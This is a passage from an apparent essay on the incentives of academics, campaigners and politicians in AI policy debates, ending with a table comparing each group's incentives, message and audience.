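Most academics receive a university salary, and those with tenure can be wrong about superintelligence without losing their jobs. They still compete for grants, recognition from other researchers, and the attention of officials. Researchers benefit when funders consider their subject urgent, whether they study discrimination by algorithms or loss of control over AI.

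Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who emphasises present harms, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, while she said it had fired her. In 2021 she started her own research institute with money from philanthropic foundations. She seems to have lost a well-paid job because of her criticism, which is some evidence that she is sincere, although the dispute also made her much better known.

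Critics like Gebru have reason to worry that different dangers compete for policymakers' attention. The Super Intelligence Force's first report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, with no mention of discrimination or jobs. But Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that same week over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Different parts of government can work on different dangers, so attention to one doesn't always reduce attention to another.

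People who fear superintelligence can accuse these critics of protecting their own grants. Both sides compete for money and attention, so the accusation of self-interest applies to both. A count of grants and official hearings on each side's subject over several years would show whether one subject had displaced the other.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who treat AI as an ordinary technology, have different incentives. Their view sets them apart from both enthusiasts and people who predict catastrophe, which helps them attract readers. It is also useful to officials who want to avoid drastic measures. They would lose credibility if AI transformed the economy within a few years, but their forecast of change over decades can't be confirmed soon.

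They can answer the charge of self-interest by pointing to their recommendations. Audits and monitoring would be useful even if AI advanced faster than they expect, and these measures impose costs on the companies that benefit from a reassuring message.

| Group | Main incentive | Preferred message | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and his allies | Economic growth, donations and a lead over China | The danger is manageable and America must win | Republican voters, investors and technology donors |
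| Populist Republicans such as Bannon | Influence over the party's base | Technology leaders and China have too much power | Trump supporters who distrust Silicon Valley |
| Sanders, Ansari and their allies | Votes, small donations and control of the party's agenda | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Democratic voters and activists |
| Campaigners who warn about superintelligence | Donations, attention and access to lawmakers | Nobody knows how to control it | Lawmakers, journalists and donors |
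| Campaigners against strict rules | Industry donations, or belief in free markets | Heavy or conflicting rules would help China and hurt innovation | Lawmakers and candidates |
| Academics who stress present harms | Grants, reputation and policy attention | Deal with the harm AI is already doing | Researchers, regulators and foundations |
| Academics who treat AI as ordinary technology | Reputation and influence on policy | Change will be gradual and people can manage it | Officials, researchers and general readers |
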